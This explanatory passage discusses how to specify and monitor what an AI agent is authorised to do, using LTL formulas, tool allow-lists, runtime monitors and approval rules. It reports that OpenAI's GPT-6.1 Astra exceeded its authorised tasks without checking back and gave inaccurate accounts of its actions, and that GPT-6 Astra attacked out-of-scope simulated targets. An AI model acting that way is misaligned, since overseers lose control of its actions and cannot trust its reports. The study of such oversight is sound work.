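In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

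The requirement that the model failed is easy to write in LTL:

always (the agent takes action a → a is authorised)

A single run is enough to show a violation. The formula doesn't refer to alternatives the agent didn't take, so it doesn't need the quantifiers over policies that "try your best" needs. The difficulty is in the predicate "is authorised".

Tuan and Sanyal list the actions an agent may take. Their example agent, which looks for money laundering, may only flag a suspicious transaction, file either of two reports or escalate the case. Barke and Murali likewise suggest forbidding whatever the designer hasn't explicitly allowed. An email agent that may only read and answer messages would then violate its specification by leaking a password, if the leak appears in the log.

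A list of tools may still be too coarse. If "send email" is on the refund agent's list, the agent can send a customer's address to a stranger. The designer can add a constraint on the data, as Anand and colleagues do, so that the agent may write only to the customer who placed the order.

This is much harder for an agent that writes software, because its main tool may be one that runs programs. Contacting an outside server is part of a program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no method can decide for every program whether it will ever do so. A monitor could instead watch the program run and block any connection to a server that isn't on the list. The predicate is then easy to evaluate, but only because the log now records network connections as well as tool calls.

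Even a complete log doesn't show what the user has permitted. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. Most users would let it edit the faulty function, some would let it install a new library, and few would want it to delete the test, but the request mentions none of these actions. "Authorised" means something like "what this user would agree to", which raises the same problem as "promptly" did for deliveries.

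The agent could ask. We can require this with another simple formula:

(the agent does not take action a) weakly until (the user approves a)

Approval is an event in the log, so a monitor can check this rule without guessing what the user wants. But if each approval takes ten seconds, an agent that takes 200 actions would need more than half an hour of the user's attention. If routine actions are exempt, someone has to define "routine", and if the user answers "yes, do whatever it takes to fix it", someone has to decide which actions that covers.

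OpenAI faces a similar trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

An exact list doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets even after testers told it that everything not listed was out of scope.
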